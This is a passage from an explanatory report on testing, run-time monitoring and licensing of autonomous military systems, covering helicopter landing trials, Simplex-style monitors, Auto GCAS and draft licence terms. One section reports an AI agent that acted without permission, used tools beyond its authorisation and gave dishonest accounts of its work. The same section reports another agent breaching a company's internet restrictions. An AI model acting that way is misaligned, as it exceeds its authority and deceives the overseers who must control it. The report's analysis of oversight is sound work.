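| Who set up or chose the landing areas | Test team | Marines |
| Standard | Contract requirements | Judgement of the safety pilot |
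| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 (the flight-by-flight table adds up to 47) |
| Verdict | Pass | Unsuitable for the mission |

In the scripted flights, the system had to find a site that was large enough, fairly level and clear of obstacles, including boxes the test team had put there. It also had to pass the golf-cart test described earlier. It completed all 33 landings without a safety problem. The researchers had chosen a pass mark of 25 landings for the study. Even if the landings were independent, 25 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 11%, and 33 only those above about 9%.

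The Californian desert was full of shrubs and tumbleweeds. The system treated anything 11 inches (28 cm) high as an obstacle, while a pilot would have known the helicopter's downwash would blow many of the plants away. On the first desert flight, it accepted only two of the four areas it examined. On another flight, Marines marked the landing spot with sandbags, as they normally do for pilots. The system treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose somewhere else, so the pilot took over and landed where the helicopter could refuel. A pilot had to land manually to deliver water to Marines because the system could not find an acceptable place among the bushes.

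The system's developers had feared that its laser sensor would not see through the dust that a helicopter stirs up over a desert, but the system landed successfully even when dust completely hid the ground from the crew.

Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who qualify helicopter pilots. The officers all agreed that the system could not make decisions now reserved for those pilots. They expected a pilot to look for the best available site, but the system stopped looking once it found an acceptable one. On one flight it picked sites too close to a road and to people on the ground, although both met its requirements.

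Yet none of its decisions would have been unsafe, according to Costello and colleagues. It typically failed by refusing a usable site or choosing an inconvenient one. Aurora had programmed it with large safety margins for a demonstration and never intended it for operational use. For bounded trust, this is more encouraging than the verdict, because the system mostly stayed within its limits in unfamiliar surroundings. A commander might still find it useful for deliveries to cleared sites.

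The evidence for its safety is limited, however. All the landings together would only rule out a dangerous failure rate above about 4%, and the same expert test pilot supervised every flight. Engineers also cannot relax the obstacle limit without testing again, because software that ignores shrubs might also ignore a tree stump.

The two verdicts also show how much the result depends on the oracle. The contract was a clear standard but left out much of what makes a site suitable. The pilot's judgement covered more, though another pilot might have scored some sites differently.

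Other developers are working on similar tasks. *Close Enough for Comfort* (2025) describes a system from Canada's National Research Council that lands a helicopter at unprepared sites without hovering first. The council has demonstrated it in various conditions, including poor visibility. Aerospace Testing International's *Airbus completes first autonomous helicopter flight with Shield AI software* reports that Airbus has flown an H145 helicopter under the control of Shield AI's Hivemind software, as part of its work on a logistics aircraft for the US Marine Corps. The companies installed the software in under two months. A first flight is an important engineering step, but one success is almost no evidence of reliability, because by the same calculation as before it only rules out a failure rate above 95%.

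### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense published its guidebook for people who test autonomous military systems in September 2025. Its advice is not binding, but it summarises policies that are. The most important is the directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires realistic testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The directive applies only to weapons, but the guidebook recommends the same principles for all autonomous systems.

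Much of the guidebook's advice concerns limits. Testers should help write the requirements, so that each one is measurable, and then design trials that cover the whole range of conditions in which people expect the system to work. The recommended methods include automated searches for the boundaries where performance changes, and assurance cases, which are similar to dependability cases. The guidebook lists assurance cases as helpful for 13 of the 15 challenges it identifies.

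Testers cannot yet check every combination of weather, terrain, other traffic and enemy actions, because there can be billions or trillions of them. Measures of how well people and machines work together are also not yet comprehensive or mature, which is a serious gap for a licence that covers a whole team.

Missions also change after testing. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. Testers would probably have to show that such a new use works for an autonomous system, because no operator is continuously in control to adapt it. The guidebook also warns that excessive retesting can delay a capability that troops need.

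Advice only helps programmes that recognise it applies to them. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none said yes, although the center itself had counted several hundred that did. Concerns about budgets or politics may have influenced the answers, but people also disagree about what counts as AI.

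Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to test, because a test result describes them only at the time of the test. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable at first, but it could later keep the vehicle off a dirt road that it had crossed safely in every trial.

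## Detecting when a system leaves its limits

If the wind rises towards the reconnaissance aircraft's 10 m/s limit during a flight, its run-time monitor has to detect the change in time, even without a radio link to the operator. Run-time assurance is the engineering term for combining such a monitor with a backup that can take over.

### Monitors and backups

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which consists of a complex main controller, a monitor and a simple backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out its basic rule. The reconnaissance aircraft would apply it many times a second:

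1. The main controller proposes an action, such as turning between two trees.
2. The monitor predicts the aircraft's position and speed a moment later if it makes the turn.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is safe.
4. If it is, the turn goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup controller takes over and, for example, climbs.

A state is safe only if the machine is inside its limits and the backup can keep it there from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. If a car can brake at 5 m/s², its highest safe speed *d* metres from the wall is √(2 × 5 × *d*) m/s, which is 20 m/s at 40 metres and 10 m/s at 10 metres.

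Engineers can work out the safe states in advance, as in this formula, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. Simulation suits complicated machines better, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Either way, the manoeuvre has to end in a state that the machine can maintain. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs clear airspace in which to circle.

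Run-time assurance is attractive mainly because engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup to a high standard. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody can fully check, and developers can update it without repeating the safety verification. An update could still spoil the reconnaissance aircraft's photographs, so the aircraft's envelope should still name a software version. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, describes how to use run-time assurance in aircraft with functions too complex to verify by ordinary means.

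Sometimes the backup is also too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that verification with checks during operation and prove that the resulting system is safe. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

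Drawing the boundary between safe and unsafe can be harder than building the monitor. In the US Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) warn that the boundary is often blurry and can depend on many variables at once.

A monitor can also prevent every collision and still let the mission fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. The reconnaissance aircraft must land within 45 minutes, and flying home from the far edge of its area takes 20 minutes against a 10 m/s wind. In that wind, the monitor has to turn it back from the far edge by minute 25 instead of waiting for the 45-minute limit.

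### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The clearest military precedent is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on its F-16s in 2014. Here the main controller is the human pilot. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

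Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called on him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the calculation used earlier for test sorties, this rules out a failure rate above about 0.2% in the conditions flown. The manufacturer now credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy also plans to install it on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set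 To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these. The system's rescues are strong evidence that it works, but confirming the 98% figure would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore measured when pilots themselves would want to pull up, and set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

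Auto GCAS has an easier task than many monitors would have, because hills stay where the map shows them and one manoeuvre is enough to keep an F-16 from hitting the ground. An armed drone has no reliable map of where civilians are, and it cannot undo an attack on the wrong target.

Auto GCAS also has a pilot to fall back on, and it stays off if a subsystem it relies on fails. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take over, so it should treat a failed monitor as a reason to leave.

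### How early the monitor must act

The reconnaissance aircraft's wind limit is 10 m/s, but a monitor that waited for a reading of 10 would act too late. The sensor may read 1.5 m/s too low. The wind may also rise by 0.05 m/s each second during the 40 seconds that the aircraft needs to fly clear of the obstacles. The monitor must allow for both:

trigger = limit − sensor error − (rate of rise × time to leave)

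trigger = 10 − 1.5 − (0.05 × 40) = 6.5 m/s

When the wind reading is 6.5 m/s, the true wind could already be 8 m/s. It could rise another 2 m/s before the aircraft is clear, which would bring it to the 10 m/s limit.

The launch limit therefore has to be far enough below 6.5 m/s to leave room for the wind to rise during the mission. The envelope allows a launch in an 8 m/s wind, but the monitor would then send the aircraft straight home.

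The margin is a bigger problem where obstacles are taller than 5 metres. The limit there is 5 m/s, so the same calculation gives a trigger of 1.5 m/s, which would rule out flying on most days. If the aircraft could leave faster, by climbing above the obstacles in 10 seconds, the trigger would rise to 5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 3 m/s. But climbing would make the aircraft easier to see, so the commander might have to choose between fewer flights and a higher risk of discovery.

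The calculation also assumes that the wind rises gradually. A squall that adds 5 m/s in a few seconds would take the aircraft over its limit before it had time to leave, so the crew needs a separate rule against launching when storms are forecast.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A limit on what a camera sees is much harder to set. Software trained to recognise poles will give an answer for any picture, including one unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs so that the aircraft does not rely on the software's answer.

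The simplest detector flags pictures to which the recognition software gives a low confidence score. This is a weak test because a neural network can give a high score to a picture that is nothing like its training data. Other detectors measure how much the network's internal description of a picture differs from its descriptions of the training pictures. A third method trains several networks separately and flags the pictures on which they disagree.

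Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. With 5% of familiar pictures rejected, an aircraft that checks one familiar picture a second for 45 minutes would have 2,700 × 0.05 = 135 false alarms per flight. If the aircraft reacted only to five alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, five successive familiar pictures would trigger a reaction only about once in three million times. But successive pictures look alike, so the errors come in runs and the real improvement is much smaller.

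A detector's error rate also depends on which unfamiliar pictures the testers choose. A detector that reliably flags snow as unfamiliar may miss smoke, so a single published rate is a poor guide to how well it will work on a new battlefield.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would not catch every error, because the software can also be wrong about familiar ones. A good decoy, for example, is designed to look familiar. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) raises the wider problem that many of the methods now moving into defence were developed for civil uses and still have to be validated against an adversary.

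### Missed detections and false alarms

A more sensitive detector misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft flies 1,000 sorties, and 50 of them involve scenes that its software cannot handle. Its designers can choose between two settings, again with invented numbers:

| Setting | Dangerous scenes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
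| Sensitive: misses 2%, false alarms on 20% of other sorties | 1 | 190 | 21% |
| Relaxed: misses 10%, false alarms on 2% of other sorties | 5 | 19 | 70% |

The sensitive setting prevents four misses but adds 171 false alarms. It is worth using if one miss does more harm than about 43 false alarms.

For an aircraft that only takes photographs, failing to detect that it has left its limits might mean a useless picture or the loss of a cheap machine, while a false alarm wastes a sortie. A less sensitive setting is probably better. For an armed aircraft that identifies its own targets, a missed detection could kill civilians, so a more sensitive setting is easier to justify. Air defence is harder because both mistakes can be fatal. A false alarm that makes a battery hold its fire may let a missile through, while a missed detection may lead the battery to shoot down a friendly aircraft. No setting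 solves this, so the crew needs better information, for example from a second radar.

Hobbs and colleagues similarly compare Auto GCAS with lifts. Auto GCAS must have very few false alarms because each one interrupts a mission. A lift door that reopens for no reason does little harm, but one that fails to detect a person can injure them.

The last column of the table shows that about four in five alarms are false at the sensitive setting, and a busy crew may start to ignore them. The setting then gives less protection than the table suggests. A sensitive detector works best when the fallback causes little disruption and starts automatically, without depending on a tired operator to take the 239th alarm as seriously as the first.

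### Stopping or continuing in a reduced mode

A fallback action can end the mission or continue part of it. If its obstacle camera fails, the reconnaissance aircraft could turn for home, or it could climb well above everything on its map and photograph the bridge from there. The commander would still learn whether the bridge was standing, but not what was written on the lorries crossing it.

*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), lists fail-safe and fail-functional design among the possible ways to handle failures that nobody predicted. According to the paper, today's aircraft and spacecraft largely rely on people to deal with such failures.

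Stopping is often the safest response to something unfamiliar on a civil road, but in combat it can be the most dangerous. If an autonomous supply lorry stops because its detector does not recognise an object ahead, and the object is part of an ambush, the lorries behind are stuck under fire. False alarms would make needless stops common. If each of ten lorries averages one needless stop every ten hours of driving, a two-hour journey has about an 86% chance of at least one. A better fallback might be to slow down, follow the tracks of the lorry in front and alert the convoy commander.

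An enemy may follow an aircraft back to its launch site or capture one that lands early. AIAA notes that armed forces may prefer to destroy a vehicle rather than let an adversary capture its technology, and may accept its loss if the mission succeeds. A fallback copied from civil aviation, where the priority is to protect passengers and bystanders, may therefore be wrong for a military aircraft.

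A reduced mode needs its own test evidence. The aircraft enters it only when something has gone wrong, so ordinary test flights reveal little about it. Testers would have to switch off the obstacle camera and fly the mission at the greater height. If they have not, the commander has no good reason to prefer the reduced mode to going home, unless going home is clearly worse.

The commander should choose the fallback before launch, because the best choice depends on where the aircraft is going. Over friendly territory, it might land in the nearest field, but near the enemy it might need to keep flying even at the risk of a crash.

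### Instructions and enforced limits

A developer can tell a learned agent to stay within its limits, or build a barrier outside the agent that blocks actions beyond them. For example, the developer could tell the aircraft's planning software to stay inside the assigned area, or use an authority check like the one in Gillespie's hierarchy to reject any route that crosses the boundary. The instruction works only to the extent that the agent follows it, whereas the barrier works regardless, as long as the agent can't get around it.

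A civilian case shows the weakness of relying on an agent to stay within its authority. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. Its head of safety systems told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. According to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of whether it kept to its limits.

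The same official described a trade-off in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Developers want an agent to persist when a task becomes difficult but stop at the limits of its authority, and training that improves one can weaken the other. A barrier outside the agent avoids some of this conflict, because developers can train the agent to persist without weakening the barrier.

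Barriers can have holes, however. Mint also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions. Testers should therefore try to breach the barrier as well as test the agent.

Instructions remain useful for limits that nobody can express as a simple check, such as "do not draw attention to the farm". Using both instructions and the barrier makes sense where possible. If the planning software follows its instructions, the barrier will rarely have to block anything. If the number of blocked routes rose, engineers would know that the software's behaviour had changed, before it caused any harm.

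According to Livermore and Leonard, a separate monitor can also resist corrupted software and check commands from the ground, but it needs sound information to do so. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, the planning software and the monitor may both place the aircraft inside its area when it has left. The monitor should therefore have at least one independent source of information, such as motion sensors that track the aircraft's movement without an outside signal. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that each component is still running and that incoming data fall within a reasonable range.

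### Telling the commander and restoring trust

AIAA lists three things that people need to know about an autonomous teammate: what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. In a useful message, the reconnaissance aircraft might report that the wind reading has reached 6.6 m/s, that it is leaving the trees and will land at 14:20, and that it has not photographed the bridge. A commander whose troops are waiting to cross may care most about the missing photograph.

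The message should distinguish a trigger from a breach. At 6.6 m/s the monitor has acted early, as designed, but at 10.5 m/s the aircraft is outside its envelope. A crew that sees the same warning for both will struggle to tell a routine return from an emergency. If a radio message would reveal the aircraft's position, the commander may want the aircraft to store the report until it lands.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it did this as soon as the wind reading fell below 6.5 m/s, a variable wind could make the aircraft turn back and forth between the target and home. Engineers can prevent this with a latch, which keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition holds. For instance, the reading might have to stay below 5.5 m/s for three minutes, or an operator might have to approve the switch back. Auto GCAS uses a temporary latch that releases when the aircraft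 is on a path clear of the ground. It notifies the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and records each recovery.

Restoring the commander's trust takes longer than returning control to the software, and it should depend on the records. If the aircraft turned back at 6.5 m/s and the wind never exceeded 10 m/s, the monitor worked and the commander has no reason to trust the aircraft less. If the alarm was false, the aircraft may still be safe to use, but engineers should find out what caused it. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that machines are perfect, so errors quickly damage their trust. A prompt explanation might stop a crew from switching off a monitor they still need.

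The case is most serious if the wind exceeded 10 m/s before the aircraft got clear. Suppose the records show that the wind rose by 0.1 m/s each second, twice the assumed rate. The trigger should have been 10 − 1.5 − (0.1 × 40) = 4.5 m/s, and every earlier flight made at wind readings between 4.5 and 6.5 m/s had less protection than its crew believed. The commander should stop flying in those winds until engineers have corrected and tested the trigger, and the licensing authority may need to suspend the licence.

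The commander need not lose trust in everything the aircraft does. A faulty wind sensor on one aircraft is no reason to doubt its camera, or the sensors on other aircraft. But a wrong assumption about how fast the wind rises affects every aircraft that uses the same trigger, including those that have never had a problem.

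## What a licence says and who grants it

A commander preparing a mission has little time to read a dependability case and may lack the training to judge one. Another body has to examine the evidence beforehand and turn it into a licence, a short document that states what the system may do, where and with whom. That body needs the power to refuse, restrict or withdraw the licence.

### Licensing by evidence

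Tate and colleagues call their 2016 proposal evidence-based licensure. A licence would specify a way of operating as well as missions and environments. The same aircraft might fly under close control, with a person approving each leg of the route, or plan the whole sortie itself. Showing that the aircraft is dependable is easier in some modes than in others, so the authority would probably license the modes at different times. If a licence covers a team, a crew without the right training could not use the aircraft under that licence.

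In the earlier staged example, the army could start using the reconnaissance aircraft before its permission covered general operations. Tate and colleagues consider limited use justified once the licensed missions are useful in themselves. For example, a drone that will eventually work day and night in all weathers might begin with daytime photography in fair weather and low wind.

Records from those flights would then count as evidence for a wider licence, but they would cover only light wind, because a crew that obeys a light-wind licence never flies in strong wind. Fifteen weeks at 20 sorties a week would produce records of 300 sorties, none of them in strong wind. The records can still help indirectly. If the aircraft drifts 0.4 metres beside a 2-metre hedge in a wind of 1 m/s, and 1.6 metres in a wind of 4 m/s, the drift formula used earlier looks sound, and testers can try 6 m/s with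 more confidence. They would still have to make those flights, under a separate permission for testing.

A system that learns in service would need new tests at intervals, or whenever its monitor showed that its decisions were moving away from the standard. If it did badly in the tests, the authority could narrow its licence, or engineers could reset the software to its original state.

IDA restated the proposal three years later in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019), which adds that the evidence should cover how a system reaches its decisions. An aircraft that hits a tree may have failed to see it, failed to recognise it as a tree, lacked the information that trees are solid, planned a bad route, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. Tate argues that an authority can be confident about untested situations if the system consistently acts for the right reasons.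 This is a demanding standard for a neural network, because engineers often cannot tell why it made a decision.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon adopted the scheme. Tate pointed out that some defence safety bodies already work much like certifiers, but their work is poorly connected to development and to other testing. He expected connecting them to be a major cultural and organisational challenge. Some parts of the idea have since appeared separately, such as the assurance cases in the Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook.

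### A licence for the reconnaissance aircraft

A one-page licence might look like this, again with invented details. It covers only low obstacles because, near taller ones, the monitor would send the aircraft home in almost any wind.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Aircraft R1, flight software 4.2, monitor 1.3 | An untested update inheriting an old approval |
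| Missions | Photographing fixed sites and parked vehicles | Crews sliding into new uses, such as directing artillery |
| Conditions | Wind reading up to 5 m/s at launch; gusts up to 10 m/s in flight; obstacles up to 5 m; survey under 30 days old; one named area closed to other aircraft; 45 minutes | Flights in conditions for which there is no evidence |
| Authority limits | May choose its route inside the area; must ask before following a vehicle or leaving the area; may never go below 50 m near houses | Actions that the commander did not delegate |
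| Crew | Three people who have passed the course and flown in the past 60 days | Misuse of a sound aircraft |
| Monitoring | Separate monitor acts at a wind reading of 6.5 m/s or an estimated drift of 10 m | The aircraft leaving its limits unnoticed |
| Fallback | Climb clear and return; if the link fails, take planned photographs for up to 10 minutes, then return | Improvised decisions in an emergency |
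| Evidence | Dependability case 7, including failed trials | Approval based on the developer's reputation |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue | Old evidence staying in force while the enemy changes tactics |
| Suspension | A breach that the monitor missed; two collisions within 100 sorties; a new enemy countermeasure | Crews flying on while officials argue about whether to stop |

If engineers discover a mistake in case 7 after licences have been issued, the authority can use the evidence field to find every licence that relies on that case.

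The suspension rule has to ground unsafe aircraft without grounding many safe ones. An aircraft with a true collision rate of 0.1% has about a 0.5% chance of two or more collisions in 100 sorties, which would trigger the rule. At a rate of 5%, the chance is about 96%. An aircraft with a true rate of 1%, the most its dependability case allows, would trigger the rule about a quarter of the time. This seems acceptable because a suspension is only a pause for investigation.

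Any member of the crew should be able to suspend flying immediately. Only the authority should be able to lift the suspension, because the crew and their commander will usually be under pressure to resume.

Even with a valid licence, a commander must judge whether a mission is wise, for example whether a photograph is worth the chance that the enemy sees the aircraft. A licensed driver must likewise decide whether to set out in fog.

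### How existing approvals compare

US Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, is the nearest American equivalent. An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development begins and again before troops receive it, each time from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense. These officials consider its design, test results, legal review and training plans, and whether it will keep to the time and area its commander intended. Some weapons are exempt, including guns that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision. An approved weapon needs a new review, which is close to relicensing, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially.

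The directive mainly sets out a procedure. Michael Horowitz, the researcher behind the aircraft-identification experiments, was the Pentagon official responsible for the directive in 2023. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive does not apply to unarmed reconnaissance aircraft.

The update President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the new version should ensure that the AI systems the armed forces adopt respect the chain of command. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide.

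Britain approves a machine separately from its users. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe how this works in the Royal Navy. An equipment authority argues in a safety case that the machine is "safe to operate", and a separate Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities prepare people to "operate safely", and the commanding officer makes sure they follow their training. Named officers called duty holders are responsible for the remaining risk. A commanding officer may accept minor risks, but someone more senior must approve greater risks to life. In an emergency, the commanding officer may break a limit without asking, but must be able to justify doing so and is accountable for the result.

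Spayne and colleagues think this division fails for autonomous systems, because training authorities know how to train people but not how to check training data, and equipment authorities cannot rate AI with their usual software standards. They propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would first receive interim accreditation for a specific environment, then earn full accreditation through long, consistent use. The navy could withdraw accreditation at any time. Officials would ask whether the job needs autonomy before spending money on any of this.

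This proposal comes from doctoral research, and Spayne and colleagues were still checking it through interviews when they published. Most of their 20 interviewees from the ministry and industry confused automated systems with autonomous ones. Such confusion would be a practical problem for the scheme, because somebody has to decide which machines need the third kind of approval.

JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, adds rules for AI. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks and keep evidence throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need more senior approval.

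A legal review of a new weapon has a narrower purpose. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Government lawyers study the design, the test results and the intended use. They may conclude that a weapon is lawful only under certain restrictions, but soldiers will know about those restrictions only if they appear in orders or training.

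The closest civil precedent is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, although the government does not plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027. The transport secretary authorises a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances if it can do so safely and legally. It must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the vehicle's driving, but must take over when the vehicle signals them to. If a journey has no such person, a separately licensed operator must oversee it.

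| Approval | Who decides | Main evidence | Do its limits bind the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials | Design, tests, legal review, training | Indirectly, through orders and training |
| UK duty-holder system | Naval Authority and duty holders | Safety case and crew training | Yes, but duty holders may accept exceptions |
| JSP 936 | Officers or officials, depending on risk | Risk assessments and lifelong records | Mostly binds project teams |
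| Legal weapons review | Government lawyers | Design, tests, intended use | Only if orders or training repeat them |
| Automated Vehicles Act: vehicle | Transport secretary | Ability to drive safely and legally | Mostly binds the company; the user must take over when asked |
| Automated Vehicles Act: operator | Transport secretary | Operator's fitness and competence | Yes |

The Act is closest to the IDA proposal, because it ties permission to places and circumstances and licenses both the machine and the people responsible for it. The Act also separates the regulator from the companies whose vehicles it approves. The military approvals all leave the decision within the defence ministry or the wider government.

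### Limits in a supplier's contract

A supplier can also restrict how armed forces use its product. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company limiting military decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can shut a supplier out of defence work, and Anthropic sued.

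The dispute over weapons was partly about reliability, and a licensing authority would be better placed than either side to settle that part. A supplier knows its model's faults well but may not know the missions or what other safeguards the armed forces have added. The Pentagon knows the missions, but "lawful" is a weaker condition than "shown to work". For example, flying the reconnaissance aircraft among poles in a 12 m/s wind may be lawful even if the aircraft has not been shown to work in those conditions.

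In its June memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

This rule partly helps licensing, because a licence would mean little if a supplier could switch off the aircraft in flight or quietly replace software 4.2. But the rule may also remove a restriction that somebody outside the armed forces could enforce. The supplier could still contribute its knowledge, without having a veto, by listing the uses for which it considers the system unsuitable. The authority would then answer each objection in writing. If the supplier warned that the software could not recognise vehicles in snow, the authority could overrule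 the warning only by citing evidence that the software could.

### Updates and combinations

The model licence names a software version, so after every update the old evidence may no longer apply. A full collision test takes about a month. If the developer released an update every month and crews had to install each one, the aircraft would never have a valid licence.

Tate and colleagues say each design change requires a "double effort", first to make the change and then to license the result. They want efficient tests that show whether a change has damaged something that used to work, but they consider designing such tests an open research problem.

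A run-time monitor reduces the work only for updates that leave the monitor and its fallback unchanged. An update to the monitor would need the full collision test. Crews could keep flying the old version in the meantime, unless the update repairs a fault that an enemy has learned to exploit.

The authority also needs to know what has changed. New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help an examiner trace a change but would not show how a retrained neural network will behave, so the authority would still need test results.

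Combining licensed systems is harder. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft sends the position of a parked vehicle to a gun that has its own licence. The position may be wrong by 20 metres, which hardly matters for a photograph, but the gun's testers assumed that every position would be accurate to within 10 metres. The shell could then hit the house next door even if both systems work as their testers expected.

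Adding up the parts' failure rates does not solve this. If three parts each fail on no more than 1% of missions, then no more than 3% of missions will involve a failure, whether or not the failures are related. But this assumes that each part is as reliable in the combination as it was alone, and the gun is less reliable because it now receives worse information than it did in testing. The combination therefore needs its own trials and its own licence, starting with easy missions. Spayne and colleagues would also have the examiners look for unintended connections to other systems and people.

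A combination can even become a new kind of weapon. Software could take in the pictures, pick a target and order the gun to fire, while neither the aircraft nor the gun chooses whom to attack. CSIS argues that regulators should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, officials could approve every piece of equipment without anyone reviewing the software that picks the target.

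### Urgent need

Commanders will sometimes want a system before the authority has finished its work. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of a weapon, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision under which the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days. The notice would describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last.

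Urgency can also change ordinary approvals, as the Pentagon's rules on defences against drones show. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up these approvals, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. They must use approvals that other services have already given, and issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

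There is a good case for this, because a base without defences may lose people to a drone attack while officials repeat a test that another service has already done. Interim approvals also resemble the staged licences that IDA proposed. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to the Pentagon announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

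Two of its rules need care, however. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Somebody has to decide which changes are material, and a move from a desert base to a crowded port might not seem like one if the equipment stays the same. Officials must also send a written explanation of every refusal to a central task force. This discourages lazy refusals, but it may also push officials who have doubts to approve.

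A waiver for the reconnaissance aircraft should cover one mission, name the commander who accepts the risk and expire within a day or so. Repeated waivers should not turn into a licence, because twelve successful flights under them would rule out only failure rates above about 22%, and crews may have chosen the calmest moments of each windy day to fly.

### When a ministry licenses itself

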